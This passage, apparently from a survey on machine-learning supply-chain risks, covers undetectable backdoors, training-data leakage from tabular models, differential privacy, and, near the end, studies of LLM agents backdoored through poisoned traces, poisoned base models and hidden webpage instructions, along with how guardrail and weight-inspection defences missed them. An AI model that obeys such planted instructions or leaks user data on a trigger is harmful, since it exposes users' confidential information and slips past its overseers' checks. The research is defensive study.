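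Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The backdoor comes with a key, which lets its owner find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The owner's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), while the statistical difference between honest and backdoored models shrinks roughly as √(m/n). When the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would therefore have little chance of telling them apart. The supplier could also use the key to prove that it had trained the model. The result doesn't cover networks that train their first layer, as most do.

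Other researchers have attacked networks closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in finished image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. On CIFAR10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three detection tools did little better than guessing. The attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Anyone who had the original model would notice an eight-point drop, but a customer who had never seen the original would have no baseline for comparison.

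Their proof shows that an inspector can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that an ordinary clean model doesn't contain this noise. Their own attack strengthens a direction that the network has already learned to use to separate two classes. It worked on similar networks, and none of five defences stopped it without also making the model useless. But they only conjecture that it is undetectable. As of 2026, no published attack combines a normally trained deep network, a practical method and a full proof of undetectability against the original clean model.

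The supplier also needs to control more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only add labelled examples can't create a trigger rule that is practically impossible to work out. If the model learned the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples could train a model to learn it too. The defender would first have to collect examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. Still, the result suggests that the cryptographic threat comes much more from whoever runs the training or edits the parameters than from someone who only contributes data.

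### Checking the training instead of the model

If inspecting the model can't show whether it was trained honestly, the data holder could ask the supplier for proof. Cryptographic methods let a supplier prove that it ran a particular program on particular data, without the customer repeating the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this approach in 2022 and found several problems with it.

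The proof would have to cover the random numbers, since an attacker plants the white-box backdoors by tampering only with those numbers. The customer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it generated them properly, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more computation than training the model.

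The hardest problem is that the two sides must agree on the training program in advance. This is possible when a customer only rents computing power. But people use AutoML because they don't know which program to run, so they rely on the supplier to choose. Goldwasser and colleagues left this case to future work.

Verified training would also not stop some of the other attacks. A proof that Song and colleagues' malicious code ran correctly would be valid, but the model would still contain the hospital's scans. A network with an exploitable layout would likewise remain exploitable. Someone still has to examine the code and the layout before training starts.

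### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A data holder may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method grew out of an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers up to 99, starting again from 0 after that, and is wrong for 15% of inputs. An attacker may have made 37 + 45 one of them. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20, which is 57, and 45 − 20, which is 25. The user then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82. The attacker can't predict these calculations, so each answer is probably right. All three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with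 new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost always correct.

A similar defense can work for a model that is accurate on average but wrong on inputs the attacker has chosen. If the true relationship is linear and has no constant term, the correct answer for an input x = a + b is the answer for a plus the answer for b. The defender can therefore split a suspicious input into parts that look like ordinary data and add the model's answers for those parts, without querying the model on the input itself. The 2024 paper proves that versions of this idea work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, and the proof holds regardless of how the attacker built it.

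The defence assumes a lot about the task. Nobody knows a simple formula that gives nearly the right answer for every medical scan. The clinic's missed appointments might follow something like a shallow decision tree, but then the clinic could probably train a safe model of its own. The defence is useful only when it takes less work than learning the task from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

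Simpler remedies are less dependable. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that averages a model's predictions over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. This can cancel a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, but a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design one that needs larger changes. The 2024 paper adds that a supplier could make the model give the wrong answer for every input close to a chosen one, so that averaging would still produce the wrong answer.

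Further training on clean data is not a reliable defense either. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some networks but not in others. The 2022 paper proves that a supplier can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. A data holder who tried to train such a network might notice that its parameters never changed and become suspicious.

### Whether any supplier has done this

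None of these studies identifies a real supplier that hid a customer's data in a model, published a layout it knew to be exploitable, or planted an undetectable backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that public code contains many slightly different versions of standard networks, but they believe the differences are innocent.

Large scans have found problems but no clear case of sabotage. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions one scan of Hugging Face, the main public library of models, that flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. One flagged file had a structure resembling an architectural backdoor, but the flag doesn't show that anyone put it there deliberately. Küchler and colleagues ran their own checker on models from the same library and found more than 200 that could leak information between users in the same batch. These leaks were unintended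 and came from a common method of saving memory.

Rahaman and colleagues cite real cases of attackers tampering with software packages as evidence that a malicious add-on could reach people who train models. These cases make the first step of their attack realistic, but they aren't evidence that anyone has taken the later steps.

The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because people have little reason to investigate a model that passes its accuracy test. A supplier's motives are a better guide to the risk. A large cloud service that already stores a customer's data has no need to smuggle it out inside a model. The methods of Song and colleagues would be more useful to a supplier that can't see the data, such as the developer of a free library or a marketplace program, or to someone who has broken into that developer's account. A backdoor, by contrast, could be valuable to any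 supplier whose model is used to decide who gets a loan.

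## Tabular models that keep or reveal their training rows

Some ordinary models can't make predictions without their training rows, so anyone who receives one as a file also receives some of the data. This happens even if everyone involved was honest, whereas Song and colleagues' malicious code had to hide a hospital's data inside a model.

### Models that can't work without their data

A nearest-neighbour model stores every training row. For a new case, it finds the k most similar rows and predicts their most common outcome. If the clinic in the first section built one with k = 5, the saved model would contain all 20,000 appointments. Preprocessing might have rescaled the ages and waiting times, but the saved pipeline includes the scaling, so someone with the file could reverse it.

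Queries alone can expose some of the rows. Suppose a patient missed an appointment, although the five patients most like her all attended. A query with her details returns a 20% probability of a missed visit if her row is in the model, because it is one of the five rows used for the prediction, and 0% if it isn't. A patient who behaved like her neighbours is much safer, since the answer is the same either way.

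A support vector machine keeps fewer rows. It draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training rows that lie closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Its score for a new case x is

score(x) = b + sum, over the stored rows i, of wᵢ × similarity(x, row i),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the boundary is straight, software can collapse the sum into one weight per column and discard the rows. A curved boundary usually requires keeping them.

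Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, also depend on the user's labelled rows, which researchers call the model's context. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, point out that both models need these rows, or unprotected representations of them, for every prediction. A saved copy that works on its own must therefore contain the rows or those representations.

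Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, list other things a model file can hold, such as column names and the state of the training software. They think an honest researcher could easily export a support vector machine without realising that it contained patients' records. That can happen with a hand-built model too, but there the researcher chose the model type and could look up whether it stores training data.

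### When an AutoML tool chooses the model

AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML tool that began at Amazon, can fit 13 tabular foundation models. Users seldom need to name one because they can pick a preset, which is a ready-made bundle of models and settings. The "extreme" preset includes three foundation models, Nori, TabICLv2 and TabDPT-Turbo. Nori predicts only quantities, but the other two could handle the clinic's yes-or-no question, and 20,000 rows is well within their limits.

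A user who chooses no preset gets "medium", which AutoGluon describes as suitable for early prototypes. The software then prints a list of better options with "extreme" at the top. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes also recommend "extreme" to anyone with a graphics processor. A manager who follows this advice could easily produce a model that contains the clinic's records without having heard of TabICL.

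Some AutoML tools also offer older model types. AutoGluon includes a nearest-neighbour model, and auto-sklearn's original 2015 search space had both nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines.

Before checking each model's licence, which the AutoGluon documentation tells users to do first, a hospital should ask what the saved model contains and who will receive it. The documentation calls Mitra, AutoGluon's own foundation model, "privacy-conscious" because companies can run it on their own computers. Running it locally keeps the data away from an outside supplier, but doesn't protect the training rows from someone who obtains the saved model or can query it.

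### Checking a model before it leaves

Some organisations, such as trusted research environments, have to decide whether other people's models are safe to release. These environments are secure computing platforms where approved researchers analyse health or administrative records. The records stay inside, and staff check every result before it leaves. The staff have long experience checking tables and graphs. A typical rule is that no cell in a table may describe fewer than a set number of people.

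A trained model is much harder to check by eye. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 such environments in the UK and six elsewhere, and found that none had mature procedures or tools for releasing models. They suggest that staff could withhold perhaps 10% of a large dataset from the researchers and test the finished model on it. This would reveal overfitting that the researchers had missed or concealed.

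*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for releasing models safely. One part wraps standard models so that researchers can use them as usual, but warns them about risky settings before training. Each research environment keeps its own limits in a file that researchers can't edit. A typical limit is the minimum number of training records in a decision tree leaf. The usual default is one, which allows a leaf to contain a single patient's record. The software also detects when someone has changed a setting without retraining the model.

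The other part runs the likelihood-ratio attack from the section on cloud services against the finished model. It also runs a worst-case attack that learns from the true lists of members and non-members, which no real attacker would have. Smith and colleagues justify the worst-case attack by noting that an environment can't recall a model after release, and better attacks may appear later. However, such caution may lead staff to reject models that no real attacker could exploit.

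A third test covers attribute inference, in which an attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. The software removes one value, tries every possible replacement, and guesses the one that makes the model most confident. If no single value stands out, it makes no guess. It then calculates

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of test records guessed correctly.

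Suppose the attack infers smoking status for 30% of training patients and 20% of test patients. The ratio is 1.5, so the model reveals more about the people it trained on than about others. If both shares were 30%, the ratio would be 1, and the model would have learned a general link between smoking and the other columns, which is what researchers want.

### Screening models without attacking them

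The likelihood-ratio attack requires dozens of extra models for each model staff want to check. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) looked for checks that need less computation and would let staff reject the most vulnerable models early. They studied decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). All three are common in AutoML tools.

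The study used six datasets, including records of 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 heart-failure patients and 583 people tested for liver disease. It tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. For each one, it repeated the training on ten random splits of the data and attacked the result with 100 shadow models. A combination of settings counted as high-risk if the attack's AUC was in the top 20% for that dataset and model type.

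The same settings tended to be risky across datasets. When Preen and Smith ranked the settings by risk on each dataset, the average correlation between two rankings was between 0.64 and 0.72, depending on the model type. They therefore learned simple rules from the intensive-care data and tested them on the other five datasets. One rule flags any decision tree that can grow more than seven levels deep, split groups of 15 or fewer patients, and end in leaves of seven or fewer.

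| Model type | Average accuracy of the rules | Flagged settings that were high-risk | High-risk settings that the rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91% | 68–77% | 86–98% |
| Random forest | 95% | 80–87% | 87–95% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 76–92% | 78–94% |

The accuracy figures make the rules look better than they are, because calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time. The last column is more useful because it shows that the rules caught most of the high-risk settings before anyone had trained a model.

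Avoiding those settings lowered performance only slightly. On the heart-failure data, the best decision tree outside the flagged group had an AUC for its real task only 0.0011 lower than the best tree overall. For random forests on another dataset, accepting a model AUC 0.005 lower reduced the attack's AUC by 0.13. An AutoML tool could leave these settings out of its search, and its users would hardly notice the difference in accuracy. The clinic's leaderboard does not screen out risky models, because a model's test accuracy was only weakly related to its risk.

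The second stage examines the trained model with three checks adapted from the rules for tables. The model should have at least ten fewer parameters than training records. Each group of records that gets the same prediction should contain a minimum number of people. The model should never give any outcome a probability of zero, because that reveals something about everyone in the group.

Models that failed these checks almost always showed some leakage under attack, though even slight leakage counted. Many models that passed also leaked, so the checks can justify rejecting a model but not releasing one. Preen and Smith tested whether the attack found more members than random guessing would at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and only 97 of the 73,600 results were statistically significant. The smaller datasets had only a few hundred non-members, and 0.1% of that is less than one person, so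 they could hardly have given a clear result. Results were usually significant on a different measure, which compared the records with the attack's most and least confident predictions.

In a later study, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) looked for a similar shortcut for neural networks. The most promising measure of overall risk was stable rank, which indicates roughly how many independent patterns a layer's parameters contain. It tracked the attack's AUC more closely than the overfitting gap did. Calculating it requires only the parameters, so a buyer could check a network without access to anyone's data. So far the evidence comes from simple networks on one image dataset and one table.

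### Attacks on rows in a foundation model's context

Tabular foundation models leak data in a different way, which these shortcuts don't cover. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) attacked TabPFN to test whether its answers revealed which rows were in its context. The paper compared four attackers, who differed in what they could see and whether they could add their own rows.

| What the attacker sees | Can add rows? | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
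|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Predicted class only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The figures are averages over five datasets. In the third attack, the attacker adds copies of the target's row with the wrong label and counts how many it takes to change the prediction. It takes more copies if the real row is already in the context. A partner practice that contributes rows to a shared table could do this, but an outsider who can only query the clinic's model couldn't. Hiding the probabilities would not stop the attack.

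The attacks also take little compute to prepare, because an attacker can download the same foundation model and give it different rows instead of training every shadow model, as Shokri and colleagues had to. Wahdany and colleagues used 128 sets of rows, and Alrawajfeh and colleagues used 4,000.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked newer versions, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using 1,014 clinical records about health risks in pregnancy. They built 4,000 contexts, each containing a random half of the records, so that every record was present in 2,000 contexts and absent from 2,000. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack on every record, widening its two bell curves by a factor of √2 because scores vary too little when every context is drawn from the same small pool. From these curves, they calculated that an attacker could correctly tell whether the most vulnerable record was present close to 100%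 of the time for both models, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An average can hide an attack's high accuracy on a few people, as Carlini and colleagues showed by comparing two attacks. If an attacker were right 99% of the time about ten of the 1,014 patients and 52% of the time about the others, the average would be 52.5%. The most exposed patients are probably those whose outcomes differ from those of similar patients, as in the nearest-neighbour example.

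The result is still a worst case. It describes one record out of about a thousand, and the attacker needs that patient's full details, the true label and many similar records. Each context also had only 507 rows, and each row would probably have less influence in a table of 20,000. That patient is still at risk, however, and the clinic can't easily identify her without running the attack itself.

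### Whether pretraining data leaks as well

A foundation model could also reveal the tables that its supplier used for pretraining. This would expose people in the supplier's data, who may have no connection with the clinic. A model pretrained only on artificial tables has no such records to leak, but some suppliers now use real tables because they can improve predictions.

In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) tested ConTextTab, a model from their employer, the software company SAP. They trained it further on chosen rows and then checked whether it had memorized them. A tabular model's answer normally depends mostly on its context, which would mask any memorization, so they built contexts that didn't reveal the correct label. For a row whose label could be "yes" or "no", the context contained two copies of that row, one with each label. A model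 that hadn't memorized the row should favor neither label.

Signs of memorisation appeared in eight of ten tasks, but they were modest. The highest AUC was 0.67, and anything above 0.5 counted as a detection, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Training on a single table for up to 500 passes also encouraged memorisation. Under more realistic training, the number of tasks with detectable memory fell from five to one.

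Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to detect whether whole tables, rather than single rows, had been used in pretraining. They queried each model in many unusual ways, for example by having it predict a different column or giving it wrong labels, and combined the answers into a fingerprint of up to 678 numbers for each table. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the fingerprints of pretraining tables from those of other tables.

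Such a classifier might succeed only because the two groups of tables look different. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on a model that had not trained on any of the tables.

| Model | Pretraining data | AUC | AUC for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real tables | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TabDPT | 123 real tables | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| nanoTabPFN | Artificial tables | 0.54 | 0.50 |
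| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Artificial tables, then a few real ones | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The 0.99 figure applies to an auditor at the company that built the model, who knows which tables it trained on and can use them as examples. An outside data owner has only tables that the supplier didn't use. For that owner, the AUC on SAP-RPT-1-OSS was 0.65, against 0.44 for the control. This result might support a complaint but would hardly prove one.

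Real data seems to be the main cause. Retraining nanoTabPFN on real tables raised the AUC to 0.92, while making the network about 30 times larger had no such effect. The two studies are compatible because a model can reveal that a hospital's table was in its training data without revealing whether a particular patient was in it. For the clinic's own patients, the rows in the context are the more serious concern.

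### A mathematical limit on leakage

An attack can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. It applies to a procedure M that involves some randomness, such as training with added noise. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

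P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means that one record can hardly change the chance of any outcome. The δ allows for a tiny probability of failure.

Suppose a survey asks patients whether they have used illegal drugs. For each patient, the software records the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The recorded answer is "yes" 75% of the time for patients who have used drugs and 25% of the time for those who haven't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is 0. An attacker who starts with even odds can never be more than 75% sure about anyone. Researchers can still estimate how many patients have used drugs. If 30% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is about 10%, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30.

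When δ is 0, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10, so a large ε on its own guarantees very little privacy.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues use a related measure, μ, that suits procedures with bell-shaped noise. The attacker's task is like seeing one number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, each with standard deviation 1. The best possible attacker is right 52% of the time when μ is 0.1, 58% when it is 0.4 and 79% when it is 1.6.

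The usual way to train a model privately is to limit how far any one record can move the parameters at each step, then add noise to that step. The noise makes the model less accurate, and coding mistakes can void the privacy guarantee without anyone noticing. Preen and Smith cite a review that found ordinary precautions against overfitting often gave better results in practice. Those precautions offer no guarantee, though, so someone still has to attack the model to find out whether they worked.

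### Trying many settings also spends privacy

Each use of the data adds to the total leakage. For μ, the rule is

μ_total² = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ².

This matters for AutoML because it may train hundreds of candidates on the same records. If a tool trains 100 candidates, each with μ = 0.1, and reveals all of them, the total μ is √100 × 0.1 = 1, and the limit on an attacker's accuracy rises from 52% to 69%.

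Searching for the best settings can reveal information about the training data even if only the winner is published. If two settings are almost tied, one patient's record can decide which wins, so anyone who knows the other records and sees the winner learns something about that patient. With careful accounting, the privacy loss from the search can be well below the total for all 100 candidates, but it still has to be counted. Alrawajfeh and colleagues cite Papernot and Steinke's *Hyperparameter tuning with Renyi differential privacy* (2022) on this point. A pipeline that searches in the ordinary way and adds noise only to the final training run would report a μ that was too low.

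Preprocessing counts too. When the clinic's software fills 900 blank ages with the average age, that average depends on the patients' records.

### Private models that need no search

PrivTab, a tabular foundation model built by Alrawajfeh and colleagues, avoids most of these drawbacks. It turns the user's rows into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that summary. The clinic could then delete the rows or share the summary. Later queries, however many there are, cause no further privacy loss, because nothing calculated from the summary can reveal more about the rows than the summary does.

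The software converts each row into a list of numbers, scales that list to a length of at most 1, and multiplies it by a weight between −1 and 1. It then adds up the results for all the rows. Replacing one patient removes a contribution of length at most 1 and adds another, so the sum can change by at most 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 2/μ is enough to hide such a change. When μ is 0.4, the standard deviation is 5 whether the table has 100 rows or 20,000, so the noise affects a larger table relatively less.

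The real model calculates many such sums, so it needs more noise:

standard deviation = 2 × √(H × m × L) / μ.

Here m is the number of summary vectors (128), L is the number of layers that read the data (3), and H is the number of parallel calculations in each layer. PrivTab was trained on millions of artificial tables with this noise added, so it learned to allow for the noise.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared PrivTab with privately trained logistic regression and a privately trained neural network on 33 datasets, at six levels of μ from 0.05 to 1.6. PrivTab was more accurate when privacy was strong or moderate, up to roughly μ = 0.6, but the neural network caught up at higher values. PrivTab's lead over the network was largest on small datasets.

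PrivTab took about 10 milliseconds to fit a dataset, while the neural network and logistic regression took minutes. Fitting everything in the study took 30 seconds of processor time for PrivTab, 130 hours for the neural network and 400 hours for logistic regression. The two slower methods spent much of that time choosing a learning rate, which also used part of the privacy budget. At a total budget of μ = 0.4, the search was allotted 0.2 and the final training about 0.35. PrivTab needs no such search. But if an AutoML tool included PrivTab among several candidates and used private rows to pick the winner, that choice would also use some of the privacy budget.

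TabPATE, from Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues' study of the same name, works with an existing foundation model. It splits the private rows into groups and gives each group to a separate copy of the model. It then generates new rows by picking random values within each column's range, and the copies vote on a label for each row. Each patient is in only one group, so they can change only one vote on each label. TabPATE adds noise to the votes and keeps a row only if the copies mostly agree. These labeled rows become the context of the model that the user deploys.

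The researchers tested it on five yes-or-no tasks with between 748 and 5,404 rows. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| PromptPATE, a similar method that needs real public rows | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Privately trained neural network | 51.9% | 52.3% |

Unprotected TabPFN scored 76.7%. TabPATE scored about five and a half points lower at the weaker privacy level, and at the stronger one it was not much better than guessing. When the researchers attacked TabPATE on one of the datasets, the attack did little better than chance at either level. Predicting quantities was harder, and even at ε = 10 the average error across eight datasets rose from 0.41 to 0.76, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores about 1.

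The neural network's score may make TabPATE look better than it is. The study reports exactly the same figures for the neural network and two unrelated methods, which is hard to explain except as a mistake. In the PrivTab study, a carefully tuned private network was a serious competitor.

No one has compared PrivTab and TabPATE directly, and the two studies used different privacy measures. For Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.27 and ε = 10 to μ ≈ 2, so TabPATE's good result came with weaker privacy than any level in the PrivTab tests. PrivTab looks like the better choice for strong privacy, but it was compared mainly with logistic regression without privacy protection. A user switching from TabICL v2 would probably lose more accuracy than that comparison suggests.

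PrivTab's main test also left out the privacy loss from preprocessing. A smaller test on five datasets included it, splitting a total μ of 0.4 into 0.24 for rescaling the columns and 0.32 for the model. Rescaling required a plausible range for each column, and taking it from the data would have leaked information, so the researchers had a language model suggest ranges from public descriptions. On four of the five datasets, this worked about as well as using the true ranges. None of the datasets had missing values, though most clinics' spreadsheets do.

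Software has checked the central steps of PrivTab's privacy proof, but not the program that users run. PrivTab handles only classification. Its guarantee also assumes that each person has one row, but the clinic's spreadsheet has one row per appointment. For a patient with five appointments, a μ of 0.4 becomes 2, and the limit on an attacker's accuracy rises from 58% to 84%. The patients who visit most often would have the least protection, and a manager who saw only "μ = 0.4" on the screen would have no reason to suspect this.

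## Weaknesses inherited from base models and collected data

A tabular foundation model reads the clinic's rows without changing its parameters. Pipelines for text and images more often fine-tune a pretrained model (the base model) by continuing its training on the user's examples. If the clinic wanted an assistant to answer patients' messages, the manager or a coding agent would probably download an open language model and fine-tune it on old messages and replies. This takes far less data and computation than training from scratch, but the assistant inherits any weaknesses in the base model.

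### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

At each step of fine-tuning, the software applies the usual training rule:

new parameter = old parameter − η × gradient,

where η is the step size. Full fine-tuning applies the rule to every parameter. A cheaper method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. Either way, training starts from the supplier's numbers, and a parameter that has no effect on the user's examples has a gradient of zero and stays as it was.

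A backdoor can sit in parameters like these. Suppose one unit in the network calculates

h = max(0, 10t − 9),

where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. On a clean message, 10t − 9 is −9, so h is 0. Changing the 10 or the −9 slightly would still give 0, so both gradients are zero. The clinic could train on a million clean messages without altering this unit, and it would still switch on when the trigger appeared.

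Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, as Choudhary and colleagues found in some networks, because backdoors usually share parameters with useful behaviour. But clean examples never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does not directly train the model to stop responding to it. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) credits two studies from 2017 and 2018 with showing how to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model.

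### Three ways to corrupt an agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested inherited backdoors in AI agents that browse websites or use software tools. Developers often train these agents by having a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, recording what it sees and does, and fine-tuning a smaller "student" model on the records, called traces. The attacker in the study wanted the student to send a user's confidential information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared, and to work normally otherwise.

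The experiments used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings. WebArena tests agents on realistic websites. Attack success was the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's address, and task success was the share it completed correctly.

The most direct attack is to supply poisoned traces. For τ-Bench, the researchers started with 4,000 clean traces of retail tasks and added some in which a bland privacy notice appeared in the customer's record and the agent immediately leaked the customer's details. For WebArena, they started with 45,000 clean examples, and the trigger was a page element that agents could read but people couldn't see.

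| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | As a share of the clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99% |

On τ-Bench, increasing the number of poisoned examples from 80 to 100 raised the attack's success rate from 1% to 97%. The exact threshold probably depends on the model and the training run, so a developer shouldn't treat 80 poisoned examples as safe. With 200 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each leaked it in more than 99%. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked only 8% of the time.

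The second route is to release a base model that already has a backdoor. The researchers poisoned models with 50% malicious data for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Such high rates are realistic because an attacker who trains the base model can use as much malicious data as they like. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. The clean WebArena examples came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, with the malicious ones removed.

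Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took an agent that had learned from 5% poisoned data and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, but attack success stayed above 99%. The agent could leak a customer's data and still finish the task, so a reward based only on completion would not have discouraged the leak even if the training tasks had contained the trigger.

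In the third route, the attacker hides instructions in a website or tool output that the teacher will read while collecting traces. The attacker never touches the training data or the model directly. If the teacher follows the instructions, its trace records the malicious action, and the student learns to copy it. On WebArena, the poisoned traces also had to pass two automated checks, one that inferred the teacher's task from the trace and one that scored how well the trace fitted that task. The attack was still present in 1,242 of about 54,000 examples, or 2.3%. Fine-tuning on them produced an agent that leaked data in 92% of the WebArena tasks. On τ-Bench, 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000 were enough for a 100% leak rate.

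The trigger in this attack is the hidden instruction itself, so an agent that hasn't been poisoned might follow it too. Boisvert and colleagues found that the same instruction worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before fine-tuning. Poisoning clearly made the agents more likely to follow it, but the comparison may overstate the effect. The WebArena model completed fewer than 1% of its tasks before fine-tuning, so it may have been too weak to follow some of the attacker's instructions. An agent fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better comparison.

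Boisvert and colleagues cautiously put the success rate for leaking confidential information at over 80%, although most of the individual figures are above 90%. A developer who monitored only task success would have seen an improvement, because poisoned training in the third route raised it from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16% on WebArena.

The attacks require some control over the data. An attacker would struggle to influence 2% of a teacher model's inputs through the open web, but the owner of a tool that the model uses in every task could do so easily. Automation adds to this risk because people don't read tens of thousands of traces.

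### Why the defences missed the poisoned traces

Developers might screen traces with a guardrail model, a language model trained to flag harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of these models. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, and then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Supplied traces, WebArena | Supplied traces, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
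|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

In one test, AprielGuard caught more than two-thirds of the WebArena examples from the poisoned environment, with no false alarms. These examples contained the attacker's written instructions, which are easier to recognise than a harmless-looking trigger. About 380 poisoned examples would remain after this screening, which Boisvert and colleagues point out is more than the 225 needed for the attack to work at all. But it is fewer than the 454 that made the attack work almost every time, so AprielGuard might have weakened it considerably. The researchers inferred the outcome from the earlier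 thresholds and did not retrain an agent on the screened data.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench traces because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. A poisoned trace counted as caught only if the guardrail flagged the right part of it. A developer who discarded every flagged trace would therefore remove more poisoned traces than the table shows, but would also lose half of the clean ones.

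Two guardrails that checked the finished agents as they worked did little better. On WebArena, one reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 85% and the other did not help. Neither made any difference on τ-Bench.

The last defence, Watch the Weights, examines the model instead of the data. It subtracts the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It then measures the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce along those directions and flags any later input outside that range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its alarms barely distinguished attacks from harmless tasks.

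Boisvert and colleagues blame the defence's poor results on the examples used to set its normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, which made ordinary airline bookings look abnormal. The defence did even worse on WebArena, although the range there came from traces collected on the same websites, so better examples may not be enough.

A developer could stop this leak by letting the agent contact only approved addresses. The attacker could then choose a different action, such as deleting records or emailing them through an approved tool. But the less an action fits the user's task, the easier it is to notice. When the researchers trained an agent to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent's task success rate fell to 5%.

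### Base models that store the next user's data

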